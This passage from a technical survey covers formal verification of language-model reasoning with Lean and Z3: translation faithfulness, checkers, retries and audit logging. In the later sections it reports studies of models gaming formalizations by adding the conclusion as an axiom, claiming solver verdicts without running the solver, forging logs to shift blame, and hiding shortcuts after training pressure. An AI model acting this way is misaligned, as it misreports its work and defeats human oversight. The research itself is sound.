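A frontier model writes the checkers in advance from a written policy. In one version, it first states the policy in Lean, then proves that each checker matches its rule, so a person has to review only the Lean statement. The guarantee still fails if the copy of the model extracts the wrong facts.

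Bhat and colleagues report that Qwen3-30B completed 87% of a set of telecom customer-service tasks with the system and 32% without it. Customer service suits this method well because the rules are explicit and a program can test many of them. The method suits an open-ended argument about tax law less well, because there is no list of permitted steps to check against.

### Repairing the first bad step

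Chen and Ma (2026), in *Reason Popper-ly*, combine checking after generation with checking during it. The model first writes a complete trace. The system then finds the first bad step, corrects it and has the model rewrite everything after it. This repeats until the system finds no more errors.

The problems come from CLUTRR, a set of stories about families. Each question asks how two people are related, and the model has to combine the relationships that link them. The checker is a table of combinations, with entries such as "a father's sister is an aunt". If the table has no entry for a combination, the checker leaves the step unchanged.

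A program called Popper learned the entries from traces on 200 short stories. It treated steps from traces with right answers as good examples and steps from the other traces as bad ones. This would be risky for long traces, where a right answer can follow a wrong step, but these stories needed only one combination each. Chen and Ma then compared the learned entries with the correct table and added any that were missing, so their experiment doesn't show how well the checker would work with only the entries Popper learned.

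The table shows percentage accuracy on the longest stories, which have 8 to 10 links between the two people. In the symbolic method, the model only extracts the stated relationships and a program combines them.

| Model | Chain of thought | Symbolic | Repaired trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 18.7 | 33.5 | 42.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.4 | 42.2 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 19.1 | 46.7 | 61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.9 | 66.8 | 71.4 |
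| GPT-5.4 | 59.9 | 69.5 | 75.1 |

Repair beat chain of thought for every model. On stories with two or three links, it roughly matched the symbolic method for four of the five models, and on longer stories it beat the symbolic method for all five. Chen and Ma attribute this to the symbolic method's dependence on extraction, since one missed relationship can break the chain. A trace the model wrote itself may still contain the right link.

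When a step is wrong, the system writes the correct relationship into the trace instead of only rejecting the step. If that step is the last one, this amounts to giving the model the answer. The gains therefore reflect both checking the model's steps and solving some of them for it.

The checker also shows what kind of mistake the model made. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, about three quarters of the detected errors came from failing to reverse a relationship. For example, a story may describe Mildred as Gerald's daughter when the chain needs the fact that Gerald is Mildred's father. The smaller models more often combined two relationships wrongly.

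### How many retries a step needs

Most of these systems limit the number of retries. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) calculate how many retries a step-by-step system needs. Their checker learns from labelled examples, but the calculation also applies to symbolic checkers.

Suppose the model writes a correct next step with probability at least p whenever the steps so far are correct. Without checking, the probability that all L steps of a trace are correct may be as low as pᴸ, which is about 0.1% for p = 0.5 and L = 10.

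Now suppose a perfect checker tests each candidate and the model tries again after a rejection. To keep the overall chance of running out of tries below δ, it is enough to allow this many per step:

(1/p) × ln(NL/δ)

Here N is the number of models proposing steps, and ln is the natural logarithm. With one model, ten steps, p = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 13.8, so 14 tries are enough. A trace of 100 steps needs only 19 tries, because the logarithm grows slowly.

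LogicTrack allows a first attempt and two retries at each step. If each attempt has a probability p = 0.5 of passing, all three would fail 12.5% of the time, and about 74% of ten-step traces would include at least one such failure. For a stronger model with p = 0.9, only about 1% would. When Balcan and colleagues' system runs out of tries, it returns "I don't know", whereas LogicTrack lets the failed step through.

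The calculation requires a correct step to be useful as well as valid, so that some correct continuation always exists. Testing entailment with Z3 can't guarantee that a step is useful. A model could pass every check by deriving facts about Sally until it ran out of steps, without answering the question.

Real checkers also make mistakes. Accepting a wrong step can produce a wrong trace, but Balcan and colleagues prove that the rate of wrong traces is at most the rate at which the checker makes this mistake. Rejecting a correct step usually only makes the model try again, or at worst answer "I don't know". They therefore argue for a strict checker when errors have serious consequences.

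A checker that has to learn the rules may reject many correct steps if it must never accept a wrong one. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 possible steps is wrong. The checker may have to reject up to 999 correct steps before it can identify the wrong one. If it is allowed to accept the wrong step once, it can accept everything until that step appears and make only one error in total.

Wrongly rejecting a step can also cause later errors, because the model uses the feedback when it writes again. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which rejecting a correct step makes the model propose a bad one that it would otherwise almost never write. A checker trained only on conversations with a perfect checker has no examples of this, so it may accept the bad step. In their example, training the checker on the results of its own mistakes greatly reduces this risk.

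## Translation errors that the solver cannot see

Z3 and Lean receive only formulas, so neither can detect that a formula means something different from the original sentence. The harm depends on the solver's role. In post-hoc checking, the answer already exists, so a bad translation can only make the checker approve a wrong step or reject a right one. In step-by-step checking, a wrong rejection also changes what the model writes next. When the solver works out the answer, a bad translation can produce a wrong answer with a valid derivation.

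In He and Wang's puzzle about three houses, one wrong sign in the translation would be enough to change the answer. The clue that Peter lives directly to the left of the spaghetti eater became `p == s - 1`. If the translator had written `p == s + 1`, the constraints would still have exactly one solution. The solver would put Eric, Peter and Arnold in houses 1, 2 and 3 instead of Arnold, Peter and Eric, and nothing in its output would look wrong.

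### Correct steps, altered steps and a prover

Researchers often check translations against reference translations, but the references can be wrong too. *Ground False* (2026) audited 367 formal statements from ProofNet, a widely used set of mathematical theorems, and found that 28% were false and another 27% were unfaithful to the original text.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, avoid references by testing whether translation preserves truth and falsehood. They distinguish two failures:

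- *Error induction* turns a correct step into a false formal statement, so a checker rejects a sound step.
- *Silent correction* turns a wrong step into a true formal statement, so the error passes the check.

The study started with 1,179 solutions from ProcessBench that annotators had marked as free of errors, and extracted from them 12,784 steps that a prover could check. GPT-5.2 then altered each step slightly to make it wrong. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove each translation and its negation.

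On average, three language models judged that 97.8% of the alterations made the step wrong. People checked 219 of the alterations and agreed with GPT-5.2's judgment in 95.9% of cases.

The results combine into one figure:

unfaithful share ≥ ½ × error induction + ½ × silent correction + failed translations

Error induction is the share of correct steps whose translation the prover refutes, and silent correction is the share of altered steps whose translation it proves. Each rate is multiplied by one half because it applies to only half of the steps. The last term is the share of all steps for which the system produced no well-formed Lean statement. If these rates were, hypothetically, 4%, 30% and 10%, at least 2 + 15 + 10 = 27% of the translations would be unfaithful.

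The true share may be higher, because the formula doesn't penalize translations that the prover can neither prove nor disprove. It also misses translations that have the wrong meaning but the right truth value. A system that turned every correct step into 0 = 0 and every wrong one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) reports that 19% of one leading translator's outputs on graduate-level analysis had changed in meaning. A common change is swapping the order of "every" and "some", which turns "every student read some book" into "some book was read by every student".

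### The best specialised translator hid the most errors

Four of the eight systems were small models trained to write Lean: Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun. Of these, Goedel preserved correct steps best and produced valid Lean most often, but it also had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder datasets. A developer who chose a translator by how well it handles correct mathematics would therefore pick the one most likely to hide mistakes on those datasets.

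Cornish and colleagues attribute this to training. Specialised translators learn to produce correct Lean, so they may learn to repair a statement while translating it. That helps someone who wants to prove theorems, but it defeats the purpose of a check.

The other four systems, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus, were general models, and all of them silently corrected fewer errors than the specialised ones. Claude and Gemini also had a lower total than Goedel on every dataset. However, the general models' prompt included an instruction not to correct mistakes and examples of false statements translated as written. The paper describes no such instruction for the specialised translators, so the prompt may account for part of the difference.

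In a second test, a simple program altered the steps, for example by changing the last number in a step. With these cruder errors, the share of Goedel's translations that the prover proved rose by 10.8 percentage points on MATH and OlympiadBench, 8.8 on Omni-MATH and 2.0 on grade-school problems. For the other specialised translators, the change was between −1.8 and +5.0 points. Cornish and colleagues suggest that a strong model notices and fixes obvious errors more easily. Some of the altered steps may also have stayed true, as when "17 is odd" becomes "13 is odd".

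The paper's main example comes from this second test. A solution starts with a real number x for which 3ˣ = 5 and correctly concludes that 3ˣ⁺² = 45, since 9 × 5 = 45. The program changed 45 to 51. Kimina translated the altered step with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise was impossible and the prover could prove the false claim. For the original step, Kimina had correctly made x a real number.

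A test of whether the premises can all be true together would catch that mistake. It would not catch these:

| Altered, wrong step | Translator | What the translator did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 118 | StepFun | Changed 118 to the correct 108 |
| The segment is 12 units long (it is 13) | GPT-5.2 | Left out the geometry and wrote 12 = 12 |
| Change = amount paid + total cost | Claude Opus 4.7 | Added the same equation as a premise |
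| 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | Qwen Plus | Made n a natural number, so Lean rounds both fractions down to 0 |

Error induction often happens because the translation omits a condition. One correct step states that a³ + b³ + c³ = 3 when a, b and c are the three roots of x³ + 3x − 1. Herald's translation kept only the condition abc = 1. The prover then refuted the translated theorem with the values 1, −1 and −1, whose product is 1 but whose cubes add to −1.

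### How the errors add up

Small error rates matter because a trace has many steps. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, independently, and accepts a trace only if every step passes. A correct ten-step trace then passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Translation failures compound in the same way in VeriCoT, where one untranslatable step fails the whole trace.

| Correct steps wrongly rejected | Correct 10-step traces that pass | Correct 30-step traces that pass |
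|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% |

Real translation errors tend to cluster, since one misread term can cause an error in every step that uses it. Clustered errors affect fewer traces than the same number of scattered errors. If all the wrong rejections fell in the same 5% of traces, the other 95% would pass.

The translator can also hide a wrong step by silently correcting it. If it does this with probability s, the check catches at most 1 − s of the wrong steps, however good the solver is. The check catches fewer if the system also accepts steps that the solver couldn't settle, as SWRV does.

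The two kinds of error can also hide each other. Suppose a trace has nine correct steps and one wrong one, and the checker has a 5% chance of rejecting each correct step and a 20% chance of accepting the wrong one (s = 0.2). The trace passes with probability 0.2 × 0.95⁹, or about 13%, so the checker rejects it 87% of the time. But it flags the actual mistake only 80% of the time, and in the other 7% it rejects the trace only because of a false alarm about a correct step. Scoring a checker on whole traces therefore overstates how well it finds errors.

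Translating a step again after it fails makes the system less likely to reject a correct step, but more likely to pass a wrong step that a translation has silently corrected. Suppose the system gets three independent tries and accepts the step as soon as one translation passes. The chance of rejecting a correct step falls from 5% with one try to about 0.01%, but the chance of passing a wrong step rises from 20% to 49%.

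### Valid proofs of wrong answers

A model that writes both the translation and the proof could distort the translation to make the proof work. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tests this with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic puzzles. The models wrote the premises, the conclusion and a proof in Lean. They could choose their answer in some runs, while in others the prompt told them which answer to prove, sometimes with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

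The models mostly reported failure instead of forcing a proof. When they could choose, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were right.

Claude Opus 4.5 then classified the translations behind 124 wrong answers with valid proofs, and labeled 95 (77%) faithful. Of the 29 it labeled unfaithful, 17 came from runs with the hint.

The 95 are surprising, because a valid proof from a faithful translation shows that the answer follows from the premises. If the answer key differs, the key may be wrong, the puzzle's premises may conflict, or the English may have two reasonable readings. The researchers found such faults in eight FOLIO puzzles, seven of which had contradictory premises.

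The judge may also have missed some bad translations. In one puzzle, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" in the conclusion as a design that Max adores. It gave this interpretation in its reasoning trace, but the judge didn't flag it. The figure of 77% is therefore better evidence of flaws in the benchmarks and the judging than of how often translations are faithful.

The researchers also tried separating the two jobs, so that the model first wrote the translation and then had to prove the result without changing it. On FOLIO, this lowered the share of "true" and "false" answers that were right from 94% to 71% for GPT-5 and to 78% for DeepSeek-R1.

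GPT-5 added a forbidden axiom while writing the proof in 107 of 909 runs, usually after earlier attempts had failed. In 59 of the 105 cases analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. A program can catch this by comparing the versions from before and after the proof was written, as Lean's comparator does.

DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once, but it mistranslated premises in the first stage, where comparing versions can't reveal the error. One puzzle has a premise about winning at a place and a conclusion about winning at an event held there. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its trace included a remark that this reading would make the theorem trivial. GPT-5 kept the distinction, couldn't complete the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain".

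A translation can also omit an assumption that the argument needs. This happened with contracts in *Know Your Limits* (2026), even when the prompt asked for such assumptions.

### Translating back again

One remedy is to translate the formula back into English. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested this on 150 rules from Texas traffic law and 77 from the state's wildlife code. A language model translates a rule into a formula, then translates the formula back into English. It then translates that English into a second formula, without access to the original rule. Z3 tests whether any situation would make one formula true and the other false.

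If the formulas differ, a model decides which of the three translations went wrong first. The system repairs that translation and redoes the later ones, for up to three rounds. The table shows the percentage of rules whose two formulas matched.

| Rules and model | No repair | Redo everything | Repair the diagnosed translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7 | 64.7 | 85.3 |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 84.7 | 82.7 |
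| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3 | 81.8 | 85.7 |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1 | 85.5 | 78.9 |

GPT-5.2 did worse with targeted repair because it almost always attributed errors to the first translation. When Claude diagnosed the errors and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the figures rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

The two formulas can match and still both be wrong. Suppose the first translation reverses the clue about Peter. An accurate back-translation of that formula puts Peter directly to the right of the spaghetti eater, and an accurate second formula repeats the mistake. The formulas match, so the check misses the error. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot detect errors that appear in both formulas.

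The higher match rates after repair also don't mean that the original translations improved by the same amount. In about three quarters of the diagnoses on Claude's traffic rules, the system attributed the error to the back-translation or the second formula. Repairing those leaves the first formula, the one a user would rely on, unchanged.

The test still has some value. A smaller language model compared each original rule with its back-translation. Across all the repair methods, it classified the two as unrelated or contradictory for 16.2% of the rules that passed the test and 28.7% of those that failed. This is perhaps because a rule that is hard to translate the first time is also hard to translate the next two times.

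One of the researchers also read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing the verdicts. The researcher found a minor error in 1 of the 14 that had passed and in 3 of the 11 that had failed, a difference that could easily be chance. The other eight failing formulas were faithful, so a failing verdict is weak evidence of a bad translation.

HERMES compares the back-translation with the original step, which can reveal an error that both formulas would share, but this comparison relies on a language model's judgment.

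### Two proved answers to one question

Some problems have a property that every correct translation must preserve. For example, if a problem has exactly one answer, Lean should accept only one. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find bad translations.

In one example, some children share 12 candies and each child gets 4. The question is how many children there are. The translator left out the 4 and required only that the answer divide 12. Lean therefore accepts a proof that the answer is 3, which is right, but also a proof that it is 6. A system that tested only the answer 3 would have reported a success.

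Lin and colleagues replaced the answer in each Lean statement with a blank and trained two small provers to fill it from a list of candidates, with an extra reward for proving two different answers. They then tested statements from three open translators, including a larger version of Goedel. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Problems | At least one answer proved | Two or more proved | Share of proved statements that were bad |
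|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 50.8% | 4.7% | 9% |
| AMC 2023 | 38.4% | 4.7% | 12% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.9% | 11.7% | 49% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.3% | 12.2% | 60% |
| AIME 2026 | 14.3% | 5.2% | 36% |
| All | 45.8% | 5.4% | 12% |

On AIME 2025, three in five of the statements that had a proof were demonstrably wrong. Leaving out a condition usually makes a theorem easier to prove, which probably explains why so many of the provable statements for hard problems were wrong. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

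Including further runs, the method flagged 225 statements, or 6.1% of the total. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra both judged 187 unfaithful and 17 faithful. When told that Lean had accepted two answers, both models changed their verdicts on all 17. The follow-up question was leading, but the case against the statements doesn't depend on the judges, because a faithful statement of a problem with one answer can't have two.

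Goedel had the lowest share of flagged statements among the three translators (4.5%). This is compatible with its poor result in FaithformBench, because a translator can preserve a problem's conditions well and still correct a wrong step instead of translating it as written.

With the frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol as translator, the method flagged 11 of 626 problems, or 1.8%. Between 0.7% and 1.2% of the answers that Lean accepted for the model's statements were wrong. So a current model makes far fewer of these errors on school and competition problems. But the test can't detect a bad statement that allows only one wrong answer, and it gives no information when the prover finds no proof, which happened for more than half of the open translators' statements.

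Testing all the candidates together also saves work. It matched the accuracy of separate proofs with about a sixth of the tokens.

### Discarding translations without a single answer

The same idea can improve answers as well as detect errors. Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-and-Prune*, apply it to AR-LSAT, the law school admission questions, each of which has exactly one right option. Their system works like this:

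1. The model writes 20 different plans for translating the question.
2. It turns each plan into a Z3 program, with up to two rounds of repair if the program doesn't run.
3. Z3 determines which options satisfy each program.
4. The system discards every program that allows no option or more than one.
5. The remaining programs vote on the answer.

With GPT-4, the fourth step raised accuracy from 45.1% to 78.4%. Without discarding, accuracy levelled off at around 45% as the number of translations increased. On three easier sets of puzzles, accuracy was already above 98% and discarding made almost no difference.

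Newer models have less to gain from this method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.0% with ordinary chain of thought and 93.8% with the method, using ten translations. Kimi-K2.5 scored about 95% either way.

Ni and colleagues also varied how many repairs GPT-4o could make, with one translation per question and no discarding. Allowing more repairs raised the share of programs that ran from 87.8% to 97.8%. Accuracy rose from 36.1% to 45.7% after two rounds of repair, then fell to 36.5% after three.

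The method depends on knowing that exactly one option is right. An exam guarantees this, but a question about a real contract may have several acceptable answers or none. The method also uses many tokens, about 125,000 per question with GPT-4o. Voting among 20 ordinary reasoning traces used about 40,000 but reached only 38.4% accuracy.

Some bad translations survive because they happen to allow exactly one option, as the reversed clue about Peter would. An analysis of GPT-4's errors on 230 questions found that the system discarded every translation for 19 questions and so gave no answer. It answered another 32 incorrectly. For half of those, none of the remaining translations led to the right answer, and for the other half, the wrong translations outvoted the right ones.

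## What an outsider can recheck

Some translation errors pass every automatic check, so a person who wants to rely on an answer without trusting the model always has to do some reading themselves. The records the system keeps determine how much they have to read and how much a machine can recheck for them.

### The records compared

| Arrangement | A machine can rerun | A person has to read |
|---|---|---|
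| Post-hoc checking | Each entailment test | Each formula beside its step, and each added premise |
| Solver given the whole problem | The solver, or a check of its certificate | The translation beside the question |
| Code called during reasoning | Each program | Each program, and the reasoning between programs |
| Step-by-step checking during generation | Each test, including the failed ones | Each accepted step beside its formula, and the assumptions it states |

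Post-hoc checking takes a lot of reading when the argument is long. In the example of Charlie's benefit, a reader of VeriCoT's record has to compare four formulas with the steps and decide whether to accept three premises. A 30-step trace would have 30 formulas. The error labels help the reader decide where to start, but a silently corrected step has no label, so the reader has to check the steps that passed too.

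When a solver handles the whole problem, the auditor checks one translation against the question, however long the search took. For the puzzle about three houses, that translation is a short list of constraints.

When a model calls code, anyone can rerun the programs it wrote. But the reasoning between the programs isn't formalized, and it tends to be slightly less complete than the same model's reasoning without code.

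The log from step-by-step checking has to include the rejected attempts. Without them, a reader can't distinguish a step that Z3 confirmed from one that LogicTrack let through after the last attempt at it failed. With three attempts allowed per step, the log for a ten-step trace can have up to 30 entries.

Some solvers also produce a certificate, which is evidence that a simpler program can use to check the verdict. Huang and Deng (2026) explain in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* that the certificate for "sat" is the set of values the solver found, which the checker puts into each statement. For "unsat", it is a proof that no values work. For example, suppose the statements are "x or y", "not x" and "not y". Since "not x" makes x false, "x or y" requires y to be true, but "not y" rules that out. Anyone can check this argument without knowing how the solver found it.

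Trying every combination of true and false also works, but each added variable doubles the number of combinations. Huang and Deng could do it because their formulas had only 8 or 10 variables, which gives at most 1,024 combinations. With 30 variables there would be more than a billion.

An auditor will usually need the harder kind of certificate, because a step passes the refutation test only if the solver returns "unsat". The shortest tour through Austria is similarly hard to recheck. Anyone can add up the distances, but confirming that no shorter tour exists takes a proof or a second solver.

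### Verdicts that no solver produced

All this assumes that the solver actually ran. *Know Your Limits* tested five models on passages from real confidentiality agreements. Each passage came with a claim, and the task was to decide whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In one setup, the models translated the passage and the claim into formulas, and the solver Z3 ran on them. In another, the researchers prompted the same models to classify the claim by running the solver.

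The models often reported "entailment" or "contradiction" when actually running the solver gave "neutral". The researchers call this *scope laundering*, meaning that the model reasons informally and presents its conclusion as the solver's. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding invalid inputs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%. These figures count only mismatches, so they miss cases where the model guessed the right verdict without running the solver.

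The table shows, in percent, how often each verdict agreed with the human labels and how many programs still didn't work after three rounds of repair.

| Model | Model's reported verdict | Z3's actual verdict | Invalid programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
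| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

The models' reports look better than the real solver on accuracy alone, partly because invalid programs count as wrong answers. Counting only the DeepSeek programs that worked raises Z3's accuracy from 45% to about 59%.

All of Claude's programs worked, but the paper's figures for Claude conflict. A breakdown by type of error gives 12.0% wrong verdicts for Z3 and 19.8% for Claude's own reports. If the breakdown is correct, Z3 was more accurate.

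Z3 also reached the correct verdict in some cases where the models' informal reasoning did not, from 0.7% of cases for GPT to 4.4% for Claude. Typically the model had overlooked a constraint that was already in its formulas. This gain in accuracy is small, so the main benefit of actually running the solver was that someone else could repeat the run.

The faulty programs are a nuisance to an auditor but not much of a danger, because most of the mistakes were mismatched types or bad syntax, which usually stop a program from running. An invented assumption is more dangerous because the program still runs. For example, one contract required each party to return materials on request, and the translation added permissions and lasting obligations that were not in the passage.

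Finding such additions takes careful reading, and even careful readers can disagree. Two annotators agreed on only 81.0% of the labels, and a logician settled the rest. Most disagreements were about whether a claim was entailed or neutral. For example, one passage allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. This rules out using the information for any purpose that the agreement doesn't state only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which is easy to assume without noticing.

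The paper suggests reducing this reading by having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a "neutral" verdict. A lawyer would then decide whether to accept them. In the example, that set would contain one assumption. The researchers haven't tested the idea, but it would at least give the lawyer a short, specific question.

### What the surrounding system has to log

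A model's account of a solver run is not evidence that the run took place. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes conversations in which a model presented invented output as the result of running code. Some users noticed such fabrications, while others did not comment on them. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists 53 cases of forged evidence, a category that includes fake terminal logs. In one case, an agent caused a crash and then made up a history of code changes that shifted the blame.

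Software outside the model's control therefore has to write the log. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses such logs to detect fabrication. It flags a run if the final answer presents a result as coming from a tool but the log contains no tool output.

A log needs to include the tool's response as well as the call. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examines cases in which the model makes a valid call, the tool returns nothing usable, and the model states a value anyway. An outsider could detect this only from the stored response, because the call itself would look fine.

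For the systems in the earlier sections, the log should include:

- the user's exact question and any source documents, since an auditor can't judge a translation without the original
- the exact formulas or program that the solver received, because a program may only print an answer that the model had already worked out
- the solver's version, settings, time limit and raw output, with the certificate if there is one
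- every failed attempt, and what the system did when the solver reached no verdict
- the answer that the user saw.

The model can still write a summary for the user, but the auditor should treat it as a summary.

### From the verdict to the sentence

A certificate covers the formula, but the user reads a sentence, usually written by a language model. Huang and Deng tested this reporting step separately by giving five open models formulas with certified verdicts and asking for a report. Under neutral conditions, four of the models always reported the verdict faithfully. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, reversed it in 4 of 240 cases.

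That is reassuring, but the answer was always yes or no, which is about as easy to report as an answer can be. A list of nine numbered cities leaves more room for mistakes. Hostile text in the material a model reads can also make it misreport a certified verdict.

An ordinary program can fix this by computing the answer from the solver's verdict. For the puzzle about the doctor, the program would print "Adam is not the doctor" for "unsat" and "Adam could be the doctor" for "sat", with a third message if the solver runs out of time. For the Austrian tour, it would look up each number in a table of cities. Somebody has to check that these rules match each result to the right answer, but they are short and don't change between runs.

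Huang and Deng prove that this removes reporting errors whenever the verdict determines the answer. The formula still has to be faithful to the question. If the model adds an explanation, a program should compare the explanation's conclusion with the computed answer, because the model could quote "unsat" correctly and then draw the opposite conclusion.

In post-hoc checking, the answer comes from the model and isn't computed from a solver's verdict. A program can still use the solver's results to decide whether to label the answer "verified", so the model can't apply that label itself.

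### A valid trace may not be how the model reached its answer

A trace can pass every check even if the model reached its answer in another way. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that logically correct steps can be unrelated to the real reasons for a conclusion, as when people rationalise a decision afterwards.

According to *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), a consistent chain of steps looks the same whether or not the model relied on it. Reading the steps more closely therefore can't show whether the model used them. To test that, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing a step in the middle and seeing whether the rest changes too.

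In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that small open models had answered correctly, altered one step of each reasoning trace, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on multiple-choice exam questions and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

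The written steps therefore seem to matter more when the problem is hard. The mathematics problems were altered in a different way from the other two sets, but this probably doesn't explain the trend. When Jia and Mu made the same kind of numerical change in BIG-Bench Hard's arithmetic problems, 64.5% of the answers came out wrong. The low figure for easy problems is harder to interpret. A model that recovers from a false step may have ignored it, or it may have redone the calculation, in which case the original step could have mattered.

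Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step mattered by having the model continue 50 times from each point in its trace and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps looked like routine second thoughts. One made no difference, but in the other the model found a sign error, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the traces often failed to pick out the steps that mattered. A list of solver verdicts wouldn't identify those steps either, because it shows only which steps are valid.

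Du and colleagues also found that Qwen3-1.7B was likely to reach the right answer from the first step onwards in 61% of its responses with "thinking" mode on and 24% with it off. In those responses, most continuations led to the right answer. This doesn't establish their conclusion that the model had effectively solved the problems before it began to write, because it kept reasoning in each of the 50 continuations and may have needed that reasoning. They also cite earlier research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model couldn't do well without it, which fits Jia and Mu's results.

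*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives an example in which a misleading hint changes the model's answer while the trace stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. A solver might catch that case, since an argument for the old answer shouldn't entail the new one. But if the hint were correct, the model could copy it and write a valid argument for it, and every step would pass the solver's check.

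Training can make such omissions more common. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (scoring well without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, wording associated with shortcuts became 61% less common, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

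This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the pressure on the written reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often as before. Training on a solver's verdicts also puts pressure on what a model writes. It may not have the same effect, because it rewards valid steps instead of penalising admissions of shortcuts. Still, a rising pass rate is not evidence that the traces have become more honest.

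Whether this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. A lawyer who plans to reuse an argument only needs it to be valid. But a developer checking whether the model took a forbidden shortcut needs to know what the model actually did, and running a solver on the trace can't settle that.

### Explanations built from the formulas

If a solver determines the answer, a system can build the explanation from the formulas that produced it instead of asking the model for its reasons. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SSR that does this. A language model translates the problem into formulas, and the solver Z3 tests which answers are possible. SSR then sorts the formulas into facts and if-then rules, and works either forward from the facts to the answer or backward from the answer to known facts. A language model can then put the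 resulting chain into ordinary language, but this brings back the risk of a reporting error.

In one puzzle, the question is whether Fae, a jompus, is opaque. In SSR's chain, a jompus is a zumpus, a zumpus is a numpus, a numpus is a yumpus, a yumpus is a wumpus, and wumpuses are not opaque. A reader can check each link because it names a rule, but the chain isn't Z3's own proof, and Z3 may have found the contradiction another way.

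Such a chain also gives the auditor less to read. The puzzle has 13 sentences, but the chain uses only six. If those six are translated correctly, the conclusion follows whatever the other seven mean, because in this kind of logic adding a premise never makes a valid conclusion invalid. The auditor can ignore the rest, except when checking that the premises don't contradict each other.

This saving disappears when the answer is "unknown". In another puzzle, a similar chain leads to Alex being a jompus, and the last rule is that jompuses are small. The translator wrote that rule as if it were about one individual called Jompus, so Z3 couldn't conclude anything about Alex's size. SSR answered "unknown" and produced no chain. An auditor would have to read every formula to find the mistake, since any of them could be the cause.

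Wang and colleagues counted how often each system produced a right answer with a fully justified chain. The table shows the percentages for GPT-5.4 with SSR's forward method.

| Puzzles | VeriCoT, correct chains | SSR, correct chains | SSR, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 68.3 | 94.9 | 100 |
| ProofWriter | 39.5 | 71.4 | 98.6 |
| LogicalDeduction | 44.3 | 67.0 | 90.0 |
| FOLIO | 23.4 | 42.2 | 78.1 |

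SSR produced many more correct chains than VeriCoT on every set. Even so, more than a quarter of its ProofWriter answers were right but lacked a correct chain. On FOLIO, fewer than half of its answers had a correct chain.

If the translated facts contradict each other, SSR also drops some of them and keeps the consistent set to which the model assigned the highest confidence. If too many formulas are malformed, it answers by ordinary chain of thought instead of using the solver. With Qwen2.5-7B on FOLIO, this happened for 106 of 199 puzzles. The model got 59% of those right, compared with 80% of the puzzles that went through the solver. A user can't tell a solver's answer from the model's own unless the system logs which route it took and which facts it dropped.

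## Routing, retries and running costs

Producing records that an outsider can recheck takes extra computation. Most of it goes into language model calls, because solvers are usually fast once they have a formula. In *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026) ran solvers and a small language model on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The solvers answered simple arithmetic, algebra and logic questions in 1 to 11 milliseconds, while the language model took about 3 to 6 seconds.

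### A cost formula

The number of tokens the model writes is therefore a fair first measure of cost. For a trace of n steps, let:

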